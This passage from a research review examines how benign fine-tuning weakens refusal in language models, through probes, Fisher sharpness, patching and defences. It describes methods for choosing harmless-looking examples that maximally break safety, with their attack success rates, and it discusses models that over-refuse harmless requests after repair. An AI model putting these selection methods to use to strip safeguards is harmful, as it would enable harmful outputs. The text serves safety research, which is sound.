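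| Model | Harmful compliance where refusal weakened | Retention at template's last token, refusal weakened | Retention at template's last token, refusal held | Retention at request's last token, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34–59% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23–34% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Ministral-8B | 46–92% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 | 1.00–1.07 |
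| Gemma-3-12B | 18–24% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12–48% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13–36% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13–22% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11–22% | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 54–84% | 0.23–0.26 | no such version | 0.98–1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 41–71% | 0.32–0.41 | no such version | 1.02–1.07 |

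With its original threshold, the probe at the template's last token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal. At the request's last token, it missed at most 3%. At both positions, the probe still generally ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 at the template's last token. Lee and colleagues measured AUROCs as low as 0.75 after harmful training, but their harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart, so the lower figure doesn't show that harmful training does more damage.

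### One request in three versions of Llama

A request for instructions on robbing a bank illustrates these numbers. On the probe's scale, 0 is the aligned model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, the request scores 1.02 at the template's last token, and the model refuses. After training on Alpaca, the score is 0.52 and the model answers with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, the score is 1.01 and the model still refuses. At the request's last token, the probe classifies the request as harmful in all three versions.

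The score at the template's last token doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses, though. When the same Alpaca version was asked how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.30, lower than for the bank robbery request. The model still advised against it, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Two other requests fit the expected pattern better. The model complied with a request for tools to scrape email addresses, where the score fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and refused one about stealing personal information, where the score stayed near 1.

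Across the versions with weakened refusal, the requests that a model complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the request's last token, the requests it complied with still scored 0.95. The aligned model's scores were poor predictors of which requests the model would comply with after fine-tuning (median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.68, depending on the model), so training didn't only affect requests that were already borderline.

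### How closely the drift follows behaviour

Across all 138 versions, retention at the template's last token tended to be lower where harmful compliance had risen more. The Spearman correlation was −0.87, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite. Within single models, it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. Retention at the request's last token had almost no relation to the rise in harmful compliance (0.16).

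In all eight models, retention at the template's last token was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version without it. This held even in the unusual case of OLMo-2-13B, where fine-tuning on GSM8K weakened refusal and retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA run. But the separation depends partly on the 10-point cut-off. It held in seven models with a 5-point cut-off and in six with a 15-point cut-off.

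Much of the correlation within a model comes from the large gap between versions that lost refusal and versions that kept it. Among the versions that lost it, retention tracks compliance less closely. One Qwen3-8B version trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 34% of harmful requests and had a retention of 0.52, while one trained on Alpaca complied with 25% and had a retention of 0.45. Retention also can't be compared between models. Several Gemma versions that kept refusal had lower retention than any Qwen3-32B version with weakened refusal. A provider could use retention to spot which fine-tunes of a model need checking, but would still have to test how often they comply with harmful requests.

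The two groups of versions began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way up the layers, earliest in OLMo-2-13B and latest in Qwen3-32B. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point, so it doesn't come only from the last layers preparing a different first word. In Leong and colleagues' harmfully trained Llama-2, the probe at the same position began to fail after layer 19 of 32, which is within that range.

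The drift also came early in training. Cao and colleagues checked one seed of each LoRA run after 25 of its 200 steps. In the runs that would end with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order is expected if the drift caused the loss of refusal, but it could also arise because the models always output the most likely next word. A gradual shift towards compliance would then change the answers only once a compliant opening became more likely than "I can't".

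### Refitted probes, request length and unfamiliar requests

Several checks tested whether the contrast between the two positions depended on the particular probe or requests. The table gives median retention.

| Check | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
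| Frozen probe, as above | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted on each fine-tuned version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmful and harmless requests of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest pairs | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe at the template's last token raises retention from 0.38 to 0.67, so some of the information the original probe missed is still there in a different arrangement. The remaining loss is a real weakening of the separation, at least for a linear probe.

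The probe for request length serves as a control because length has nothing to do with harm. Any training on answers is likely to change the states at the template's last token, and the length probe lost some of its separation in every version. But it lost less than the harmfulness probe where refusal had weakened, and more where refusal had held. It also sorted these two groups of versions perfectly in only two of the eight models. General disturbance at this position therefore explains some of the drift, but not why the drift follows refusal so closely.

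The near-perfect separation in the main results is partly due to the choice of requests, because the harmless ones came from different collections (Dolly and Alpaca) than the harmful ones. Matching the requests by length made almost no difference. But on ordinary and harmful requests from sources not used to train the probes, even the aligned models' probes at the request's last token did worse, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. In models whose refusal had weakened, median retention at that token fell to 0.84 on these requests. "Intact" is therefore a little too strong for unfamiliar requests, although retention still fell far more at the template's last token.

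Results on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar, challenge the general pattern more strongly. The overall contrast at the template's last token was much smaller on these prompts. It disappeared in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, where median retention was slightly higher in versions whose refusal had weakened than in those whose refusal had not.

Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor fitted on the aligned model at the request's last token would keep working after benign fine-tuning. But it would need better training data first, because in their tests the probe at that position, with its original threshold, flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unseen sources, even in the aligned models. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Aligned models often refuse these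 harmless requests by mistake, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that this position reflects the inclination to refuse more than harmfulness.

### Whether the drift causes the loss of refusal

These measurements don't show that the drift at the template's last token causes a model to comply. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and they did not patch or steer the fine-tuned versions. Training could change how the model starts its answers in some other way, and the probe's score could fall as a side effect. A direct test would be to patch the aligned model's state at this position into an Alpaca-trained version, layer by layer. Shifting the state only along the probe's direction would show whether that part of the drift is enough to cause compliance.

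Du and colleagues found a hint that the change matters. They recomputed the refusal direction during benign training and found that it rotated, most sharply in the first pass through the data. They then added a term to the training loss that penalized changes in how far the model's states lay along the original direction. In Llama-2, this penalty reduced the average attack success rate after training from 61% to 29%, while accuracy on the reasoning task stayed at 66%. In Llama-3-8B, the same penalty only reduced the rate from 71% to 63%, although a stronger penalty early in training brought it to 38%.

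The penalty helps enough to suggest that movement along the refusal direction plays some part in the loss of refusal. But the penalty may also preserve refusal by limiting change in the model's states more generally. Penalising movement along a random direction by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

Even without a proven cause, the results are evidence against one version of forgetting, because the models still had the information that a request was harmful, at least at the end of the request. They may have forgotten how to act on that information, or they may have learned a habit of complying. The probe results and the shift towards compliance that *DataShield* measured are compatible with either explanation.

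### The disagreement over audio models

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that take spoken requests. They froze the encoder, which turns sound into vectors, and trained the language model, which produces the answers, on harmless spoken questions. In the most harmful version of one model, Audio Flamingo 3, the average signal along the refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 8. That version gave harmful answers to 32% of spoken AdvBench requests. They concluded that the models still detect harmful content but stop refusing.

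Roh and colleagues also state that text models are different, because fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal in them. Cao and colleagues' results contradict this. In all 138 text models, including the 18 with every weight trained, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived at the request's last token. Roh and colleagues did not test their claim about text models but cited two earlier papers for it. One of these, Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, measured only the models' answers.

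The evidence that audio models still detect harm is also indirect. Roh and colleagues infer it from the fixed encoder, whose output for a given recording is the same before and after training. But recognising that a request is harmful probably depends largely on the language model, which training did change. A probe inside the language model would test the claim properly. Their refusal direction also has a weak basis. It compares requests that each model refused before training with requests it answered, and Audio Flamingo 3 had answered only 40 of the 520 requests and Qwen2.5-Omni only one.

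The defence experiment is better evidence that the fine-tuned models can still recognise harm. A system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 24–66% to less than 1%. A model that could no longer recognise harm should not be able to follow that instruction, unless the prompt made it refuse harmless requests as well.

### Safety classifiers as a possible exception

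Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report one case in which benign training seems to have erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained three guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. In Granite Guardian, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and the measured distance between harmful and harmless requests in the last layer fell to zero. That distance shrank by about a quarter in LlamaGuard and grew slightly in WildGuard, even though WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%.

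A distance of zero is strange because it means the average state was the same for both groups of prompts. All of Granite Guardian's outputs also became ambiguous, neither refusing nor helping, so the training may have broken the model more generally. The tests also used only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones. WildGuard looks more like Cao and colleagues' chat models, since its behaviour changed while the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts remained. But these measurements come from the final token of the input, so they don't show whether any of the three models lost the distinction at the end of the request itself.

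## A hundred benign examples and the model's last layers

Cao and colleagues measured how benign training changes a model's internal states, but they did not alter those states to see whether refusal came back. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *When Safety Routing Breaks* and traced the loss of refusal to the last layers. They argue that a benignly trained model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that its final layers no longer turn that information into a refusal.

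They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, making five passes through the data for a total of 25 updates. They then repeated the test on versions of each model that had first received extra safety training, either on 256 safety examples or on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. They measured attack success rates on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

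| Starting model | Attack success, before and after 100 Alpaca examples | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
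| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

Dolly did similar damage, with attack success rates of 65% to 80%. The rate rose from 0% to 67% for a Llama model trained to refuse with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

Llama lost a substantial part of its general ability, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss as mild. The released model lost about 31% of its margin over guessing on MMLU, and the version with 10,000 extra refusals lost about 42%. Qwen is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because its released version lost only 9% of that margin.

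The Llama with 10,000 extra refusals resisted 90% of the StrongREJECT requests before benign training and 47% afterwards, but the released Llama resisted only 45%. Zhong and Li found that the same released model refused 97% of their StrongREJECT requests. The two groups must have used different prompts or scoring, so the StrongREJECT results can't confirm the size of the drop.

### How sharply refusals depend on the weights

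To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in the weights. For a harmful request $x_i$ with refusal $y_i$, the gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ lists how fast the log of the refusal's probability changes as each weight changes. The Fisher matrix combines these gradients over $N$ requests:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{g}_i^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{g}_i = \nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

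A small step **δ** in the weights changes the log-probability of refusal *i* by about $\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The average squared change is therefore

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}F\boldsymbol{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta})^2$$

The largest value this can take for a step of length one is the matrix's top eigenvalue, which the researchers call sharpness.

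Suppose a model has two weights, and the log-probabilities of two refusals have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The Fisher matrix then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 in the first weight changes each log-probability by 0.3, and the same step in the second changes it by 0.1. The sharpness is 9, so the first weight's direction accounts for 90% of the diagonal's sum.

They computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 requests from the extra safety training. As a control, they used 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset, with correct answers in place of refusals. In the released Llama, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%.

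So refusals depend on fewer directions in the weights than science answers do. This may be partly because GPT-4o tends to refuse in a few stock phrases, and training on near-identical answers produces similar gradients. Running the same measurement on harmless requests that all get one stock reply would show how much repetitive wording explains how few directions refusals depend on.

Training on the 10,000 extra refusals reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on a hundred Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. Sharpness for refusals rose most, 11.2-fold, in the matrix that writes the last layer's MLP output into the residual stream. For the control, the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on SciQ and then on the same kind of benign data. The sharpness of its science answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same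 matrix.

Guo and colleagues conclude that benign training makes the last step towards refusal fragile again. But sharpness didn't predict which version would lose refusal most easily. The released Llama was far sharper than the version with 10,000 extra refusals, yet its attack success rate after benign training was between those of the two versions with extra safety training.

### A measure that rises as refusals become less likely

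The measure itself also has a problem. A true Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model's own predictions, but Guo and colleagues used fixed answers, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher shrinks towards zero as a model learns to give the fixed answers, even if the curvature does not.

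For example, if the model chooses between two words and gives the refusal word probability *p*, the empirical Fisher is proportional to (1 − *p*)² and the true Fisher to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the refusal word | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The empirical version keeps rising as the refusal becomes less likely. In this example, it rises 11.2-fold if the refusal's probability falls from 99% to just 96.7%. This probably explains some of the measured changes, because safety training had taught the model refusals from the same dataset and benign training then made refusals less likely. The control doesn't rule this out. After benign training, the science model still answered 77% of SciQ questions correctly, so its correct answers had probably lost less probability than the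 refusals.

A loss of probability alone can't explain the whole pattern, because it would raise sharpness by roughly the same factor in every layer, whereas the middle layers became flatter while the last became sharper. The location of the change is therefore more convincing than its size. Sampling one answer from the model for each input would give a better estimate, and Kunstner and colleagues note that this estimate of the true Fisher is unbiased and takes about the same computation.

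Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the Fisher matrix to give a different explanation. They assume that the aligned model is already at its best on safety, so that a small weight change **δ** costs about ½**δ**ᵀ*F***δ**. Most of the possible damage lies along a few sharply curved directions. Benign training may start almost at right angles to them, but the curvature of its own loss can bend the path towards them. Early in training, the movement into these directions then grows with the square of training time *t*, and the damage with its fourth power:

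$$\text{movement} \propto t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \propto (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the curvature lies in a few directions, but they did not measure the bending because measuring it would have taken too much computation.

The two explanations conflict on what safety training does. If it reduces curvature a hundredfold, as Guo and colleagues measured, the same small step should do a hundredth of the damage. Yet the flattened Llama still answered most harmful requests after 25 updates. The empirical Fisher may overstate the reduction in curvature. The updates may also have been too large for the approximation, which holds only for small steps. Llama's drop on MMLU makes this plausible.

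### Decoding and patching the first word

The Fisher matrix describes the weights, so Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal states as it reads a harmful request. They compared these states before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples, using the Llama with 10,000 extra refusals. This is the model that went from 0% to 59.6%, so their account of the internal change may not fully apply to the released Llama.

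They used the logit lens at the template's last token to track a margin, the highest score among a list of refusal words minus the highest score among a list of compliant words. Before benign training, the margin became positive in the layers near the output. After training, refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliant words' scores rose earlier and ended higher, so the average margin never became positive.

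The researchers take this as evidence that the refusal signal survives. The rising score supports this only weakly, because only differences between scores affect the model's choice of word. Scores for refusal words might also rise with depth on harmless requests, but the researchers did not report those scores. Cao and colleagues found that benign training moves harmful requests towards the harmless side at this position, so any surviving signal may be weaker.

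They then patched states between the two models at the same position, one layer at a time. If *m* is the margin in the final output, the effect of a patch at layer *ℓ* is

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched at }\ell} - m_{\text{receiving model}}}{m_{\text{donor model}} - m_{\text{receiving model}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the patch transfers the whole difference between the models. Copying the aligned state into the benignly trained model at the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

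The 96.9% can't support that conclusion. After the last layer, the model only rescales the state and multiplies it by the output weights to score the next word. Copying the aligned model's final state therefore copies almost everything that determines its next word. If benign training had not changed the rescaling or output weights, the effect would have been exactly 100%, even if all the damage had occurred in layer 5. The missing 3.1% reflects small changes to those weights. The test in the other direction has the same problem.

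The results at earlier layers are more informative, and they are evidence that late layers matter. The effect grew with depth and became dominant only at the last layer. If an aligned state from just below the last layer restores much less of the margin, something in the last layer of the trained model must still push the answer towards compliance.

But it doesn't single out the last layer's MLP. The patch changed only one position, so attention in the remaining layers could still bring in information from the trained model's states at the other positions. A direct test would restore only the last MLP's aligned weights and measure how many harmful requests the model then refused.

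### Why the two patching results don't conflict

Lee and colleagues restored refusal in a Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful data by patching at about layer 15 of 32, while Guo and colleagues point to the last layer. The experiments measured different things, so they don't show that harmful data damages the middle of the model and benign data damages the end.

| | Harmful training, Lee and colleagues | Benign training, Guo and colleagues |
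|---|---|---|
| Model before training | Llama as released | Llama with 10,000 extra refusals |
| Weights trained | LoRA additions to attention blocks | All weights |
| States replaced | Every position of the prompt and every new token of the answer | The last position before the answer |
| Measure | Share of answers with a refusal phrase in the first 400 characters | Margin between refusal and compliant words |
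| Use of the last-layer patch | The ceiling for comparison | The main result |

Patching a single position is likely to make recovery appear at a later layer than patching the whole prompt would. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Leong and colleagues found that information about harm reached the template's last token only at about layer 14. A patch at that token in a lower layer would carry little of this information, whereas a patch over the whole prompt would include it at whatever position it was.

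The two measures also need not change together. If benign training takes the margin from +4 to −6, a patch with an effect of 0.5 restores half of the difference and brings the margin to −1, but the model still starts with a compliant word. A model that starts with a compliant word may still refuse a sentence later. Lee and colleagues' measure would count that as a refusal, but the margin would not reflect it.

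Harmful data can also weaken refusal through changes to the last layer alone. When Lee and colleagues trained only that layer of Llama on a hundred harmful examples, refusal fell to between 0% and 3%, and about half of the answers were unsafe. A change in the last layer therefore wouldn't distinguish benign training from harmful training. To compare the two, researchers would have to train copies of one model on each kind of data until both refused about equally often, then patch both in the same way.

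### Whether the choice of examples matters

Another explanation for the damage is that some benign examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this with two published selection methods, from He and colleagues (2024) and Guan and colleagues (2025). They used each method to choose the hundred Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety, then compared these with a hundred random ones.

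With the first method, training on the selected examples gave attack success rates of 53% to 55% across the three versions of Llama, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The second method gave lower rates than random examples for two versions, but a higher rate for the version with 10,000 extra refusals (71% compared with 63%).

Careful selection therefore reduced the damage in five of six comparisons, by as much as 29 percentage points, but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues infer that conflict with safety affects how bad the damage is but isn't needed for it. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the second is less certain because the methods only rank the examples, so even the lowest-ranked hundred could conflict with safety to some extent. The researchers also say that the most conflicting examples did comparable damage, but they give no figures.

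The choice of examples mattered much more in Springer and colleagues' experiments. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either random Alpaca examples or a hundred that an earlier study had selected for their similarity to harmful data. On a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, the random examples raised the average score from 1.11 to 1.76, and the selected ones raised it to 3.70.

Both teams trained Llama at the same learning rate for about 25 updates. But Guo and colleagues used larger batches and showed the model each example five times instead of once. Their random examples also did so much damage that more conflicting ones could have added little.

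### Ten safety examples, or an apology

The model regained refusal as quickly as it had lost it. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues argue that the model could not have relearned safety so quickly if its internal representations of harm had disappeared.

However, they did not test whether the repaired models still answered harmless requests, and a model that refuses everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%. One of Lee and colleagues' repairs, for example, also made Qwen refuse most harmless requests. The general-ability tests wouldn't reveal such refusals, because MMLU and similar benchmarks usually compare the probabilities of fixed answer options. Even so, in both models with 10,000 extra refusals, repair after full training on 5,000 examples cut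 accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 11 to 13 points.

Fast recovery also doesn't prove that any of the safety training survived. Base models can already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so ten refusals might be enough to teach them to refuse too. Training a base model on the same ten examples would test this.

Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without training by making the answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In Llama, this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra refusals. The rate may have fallen further in the second version because that version was trained on thousands of stock refusals, which the opening phrase probably resembled.

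They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have it. But even a model without safety training might continue an apology as a refusal, because an apology is a strong cue about what comes next. The phrase restored safe behavior much more easily in the benignly trained Llama with 10,000 extra refusals than in Leong and colleagues' harmfully trained and identity-shifted models. However, the models had different safety training, so the type of fine-tuning may not be the reason.

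### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

If benign training breaks refusal by sharpening the last layers, methods that limit this sharpening should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA, which restricts the weight changes to a few directions, and ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware training. At each step, ASAM looks for a small weight change that would raise the training loss, then reduces the loss at the changed weights. This favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. The table gives attack success rates after training on 100 and then on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

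| Starting model | Ordinary full training | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.3%, 68.5% | 2.4%, 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 85.7%, 74.8% | 77.6%, 67.3% | 24.5%, 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 59.6%, 67.6% | 42.1%, 49.4% | 11.0%, 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6%, 57.9% | 32.7%, 60.3% | 4.5%, 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 72.4%, 69.4% | 18.7%, 52.1% | 0.1%, 21.2% |
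| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 67.5%, 57.6% | 24.5%, 34.2% | 2.5%, 16.7% |

LoRA gave strong protection at 100 examples and weaker protection at 5,000. ASAM helped Qwen at 100 examples but did little for Llama. With ordinary full training, most of the loss of refusal came from the first hundred examples, while general ability kept falling with further training. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama scored 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, compared with 65% when trained with LoRA.

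The results don't show that either method works by keeping the last layers flat. Guo and colleagues did not report the sharpness of the models trained with LoRA or ASAM. ASAM also flattens the loss on the Alpaca examples, which is different from making refusals less sensitive to weight changes. LoRA's advantage could come from changing the model less. Comparing versions that had learned the Alpaca data equally well would help separate these explanations.

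LoRA doesn't protect every model, even when the training set has only 100 examples. When Springer and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on a hundred random Alpaca examples, its harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 2.68 with LoRA and to 2.92 with full training. A hundred maths problems raised it further, to 3.63 with LoRA and 3.42 with full training. Their LoRA runs made three passes through the data and their full runs only one, and the extra passes may have offset some of LoRA's protection.

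## Whether benign and harmful data teach the same change

Guo and colleagues found that even randomly chosen harmless examples can break refusal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues argue that harmless and harmful examples can both teach a model to answer where it would have refused. Training on a compliant answer to a harmful request has this effect. But aligned models also refuse some harmless requests by mistake, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and training on an ordinary answer to that question has the same effect. On this view, the two kinds of training differ only in which requests the model learns to stop refusing.

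### From mistaken refusals to harmful answers

The first half of this argument is plausible, because training most strongly suppresses the wrong words that a model was most likely to write. If a model is about to write "I can't", training it to answer instead makes those words less likely, whether or not the request is harmful.

The second half requires what the model learns from harmless requests to carry over to harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a possible reason why it would. During safety training, the model's probabilities of refusing truly toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic rose and fell together. The paper attributes this to similar gradients for the two kinds of prompt, so a weight change that affects one tends to affect the other. But the paper also presents a training method that reduced mistaken refusals while preserving safety, so the two don't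 have to change together.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions for what the model learns to generalize beyond the training requests. First, the change must be large, which means that the model initially refuses many of the training requests. Second, the data must not contain a superficial feature that gives the model an easier way to fit it. If such a feature distinguishes the requests the model tends to refuse, the model can learn to ignore that feature without changing its general tendency to refuse.

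They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets of harmless examples that had the same answers. Only the first set contained a cue of this kind. Before training, the model refused 94% of the requests in the first set and 91% in the second. After training, attack success on AdvBench was 5% with the cue and 69% without it. Across nine such sets, the initial refusal rate alone barely predicted attack success (rank correlation 0.10). Removing the cue wasn't enough to produce high attack success either, since a set without one that the model refused only 33% of the time led to 11% attack success.

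The contrast between 5% and 69% is large enough to take seriously, even though each figure comes from one training run. The explanation is less secure because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot measure in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut. Without such a measure, the theory is hard to refute, because a shortcut could always explain why a set of initially refused examples did no damage.

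A second experiment varied the size of the change more cleanly. The researchers built four sets of 100 examples with identical answers and trained the same model separately on each set. A judge then rated each trained version's answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Requests refused before training | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
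| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original requests, with the same answers, gave a score of 1.00. Harmfulness therefore rose with the share of requests the model had initially refused, but stayed far below the 4.64 that the model reached after explicit harmful fine-tuning in the main experiment. The 69% in the first experiment is the share of answers without a refusal phrase, which is a weaker standard. In the main experiment, the same model reached 94% on that measure after training on another harmless set, but its average harmfulness was only 2.82, so much of what it had learned was to stop using refusal phrases.

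If the move from refusing to answering causes the damage, then training on the same requests paired with refusals should leave safety intact. Wang and colleagues tried this, and attack success fell to zero, but the model also refused every harmless request in a separate test. After training with more varied refusals, it still refused 66.5% of them, so the control remains unresolved, as the researchers acknowledge.

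Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gives better evidence that learning to answer safe prompts can make a model answer harmful ones too. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) used it to reduce mistaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but its attack success rate rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. The judge counted harmful answers, so the rise doesn't just reflect fewer apologies.

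In a control experiment on GPT-4o, Yoon and colleagues also trained the model to favour helpful answers over refusals on harmless prompts. The attack success rate was 59%, compared with 21% when the disfavoured answers were something other than refusals. Training against refusals on harmless requests can therefore weaken refusal of harmful ones, at least under preference training. This method pushes against refusals even on requests the model would have answered anyway, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training on such requests works the same way.

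### Measuring likeness to harmful training

Researchers had already tried to explain why some harmless examples do more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, measured how closely each example in Alpaca and Dolly resembled harmful training data. One measure compared the model's internal state at the end of a harmless answer with its state at the end of a harmful one. The other compared gradients, using an approximation for a single small training step:

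$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

Here *z* is a harmless example, *z′* is a harmful one, ℓ is the training loss, and η is the step size for the update from weights θ to θ′. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred random Alpaca examples led to 13% attack success. Using the hundred Alpaca examples closest to harmful data led to 71% when closeness was measured by internal states and 66.5% when it was measured by gradients, about the same as using a hundred openly harmful examples (65.8%). The examples chosen with this model also did more damage than random ones in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

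Gradient similarity to harmful answers did not by itself predict which examples would most weaken safety. Fine-tuning on the most similar Alpaca examples led to 47% attack success, compared with 53% for the least similar. On Dolly, the order was clearly reversed, at 5% and 48%. The measure worked only after He and colleagues subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests. On Alpaca, the highest-scoring examples then led to 66.5% attack success and the lowest-scoring to 3.8%.

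That correction fits Wang and colleagues' account well. The harmful answers and the refusals respond to the same requests, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic, and leaves mostly the difference between answering and refusing. The best measure from He and colleagues may therefore have worked because it selected examples that push the model away from refusing.

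The format of the answers mattered too. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions, and rewriting the answers in random examples as lists raised attack success from 13% to 55.5%. Harmful answers often come as numbered steps, so training on lists may make the model more likely to open with "1." than with an apology. That would be a narrower change than learning to answer whatever it used to refuse. Maths data doesn't always have this effect. Cao and colleagues later found that maths problems, as task-style data, rarely weakened refusal in short LoRA runs.

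Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected benign fine-tuning examples without using any harmful ones. They scored each example by the squared length of its own gradient, with a correction because the raw score favoured very short answers. They treated examples with long gradients as outliers because training on them would change the model a lot. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred Alpaca examples selected this way raised its average harmfulness to 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for He and colleagues' method and 1.13 for random examples. Examples chosen with that model also weakened safety in six others, including Llama-2-70B-Chat.

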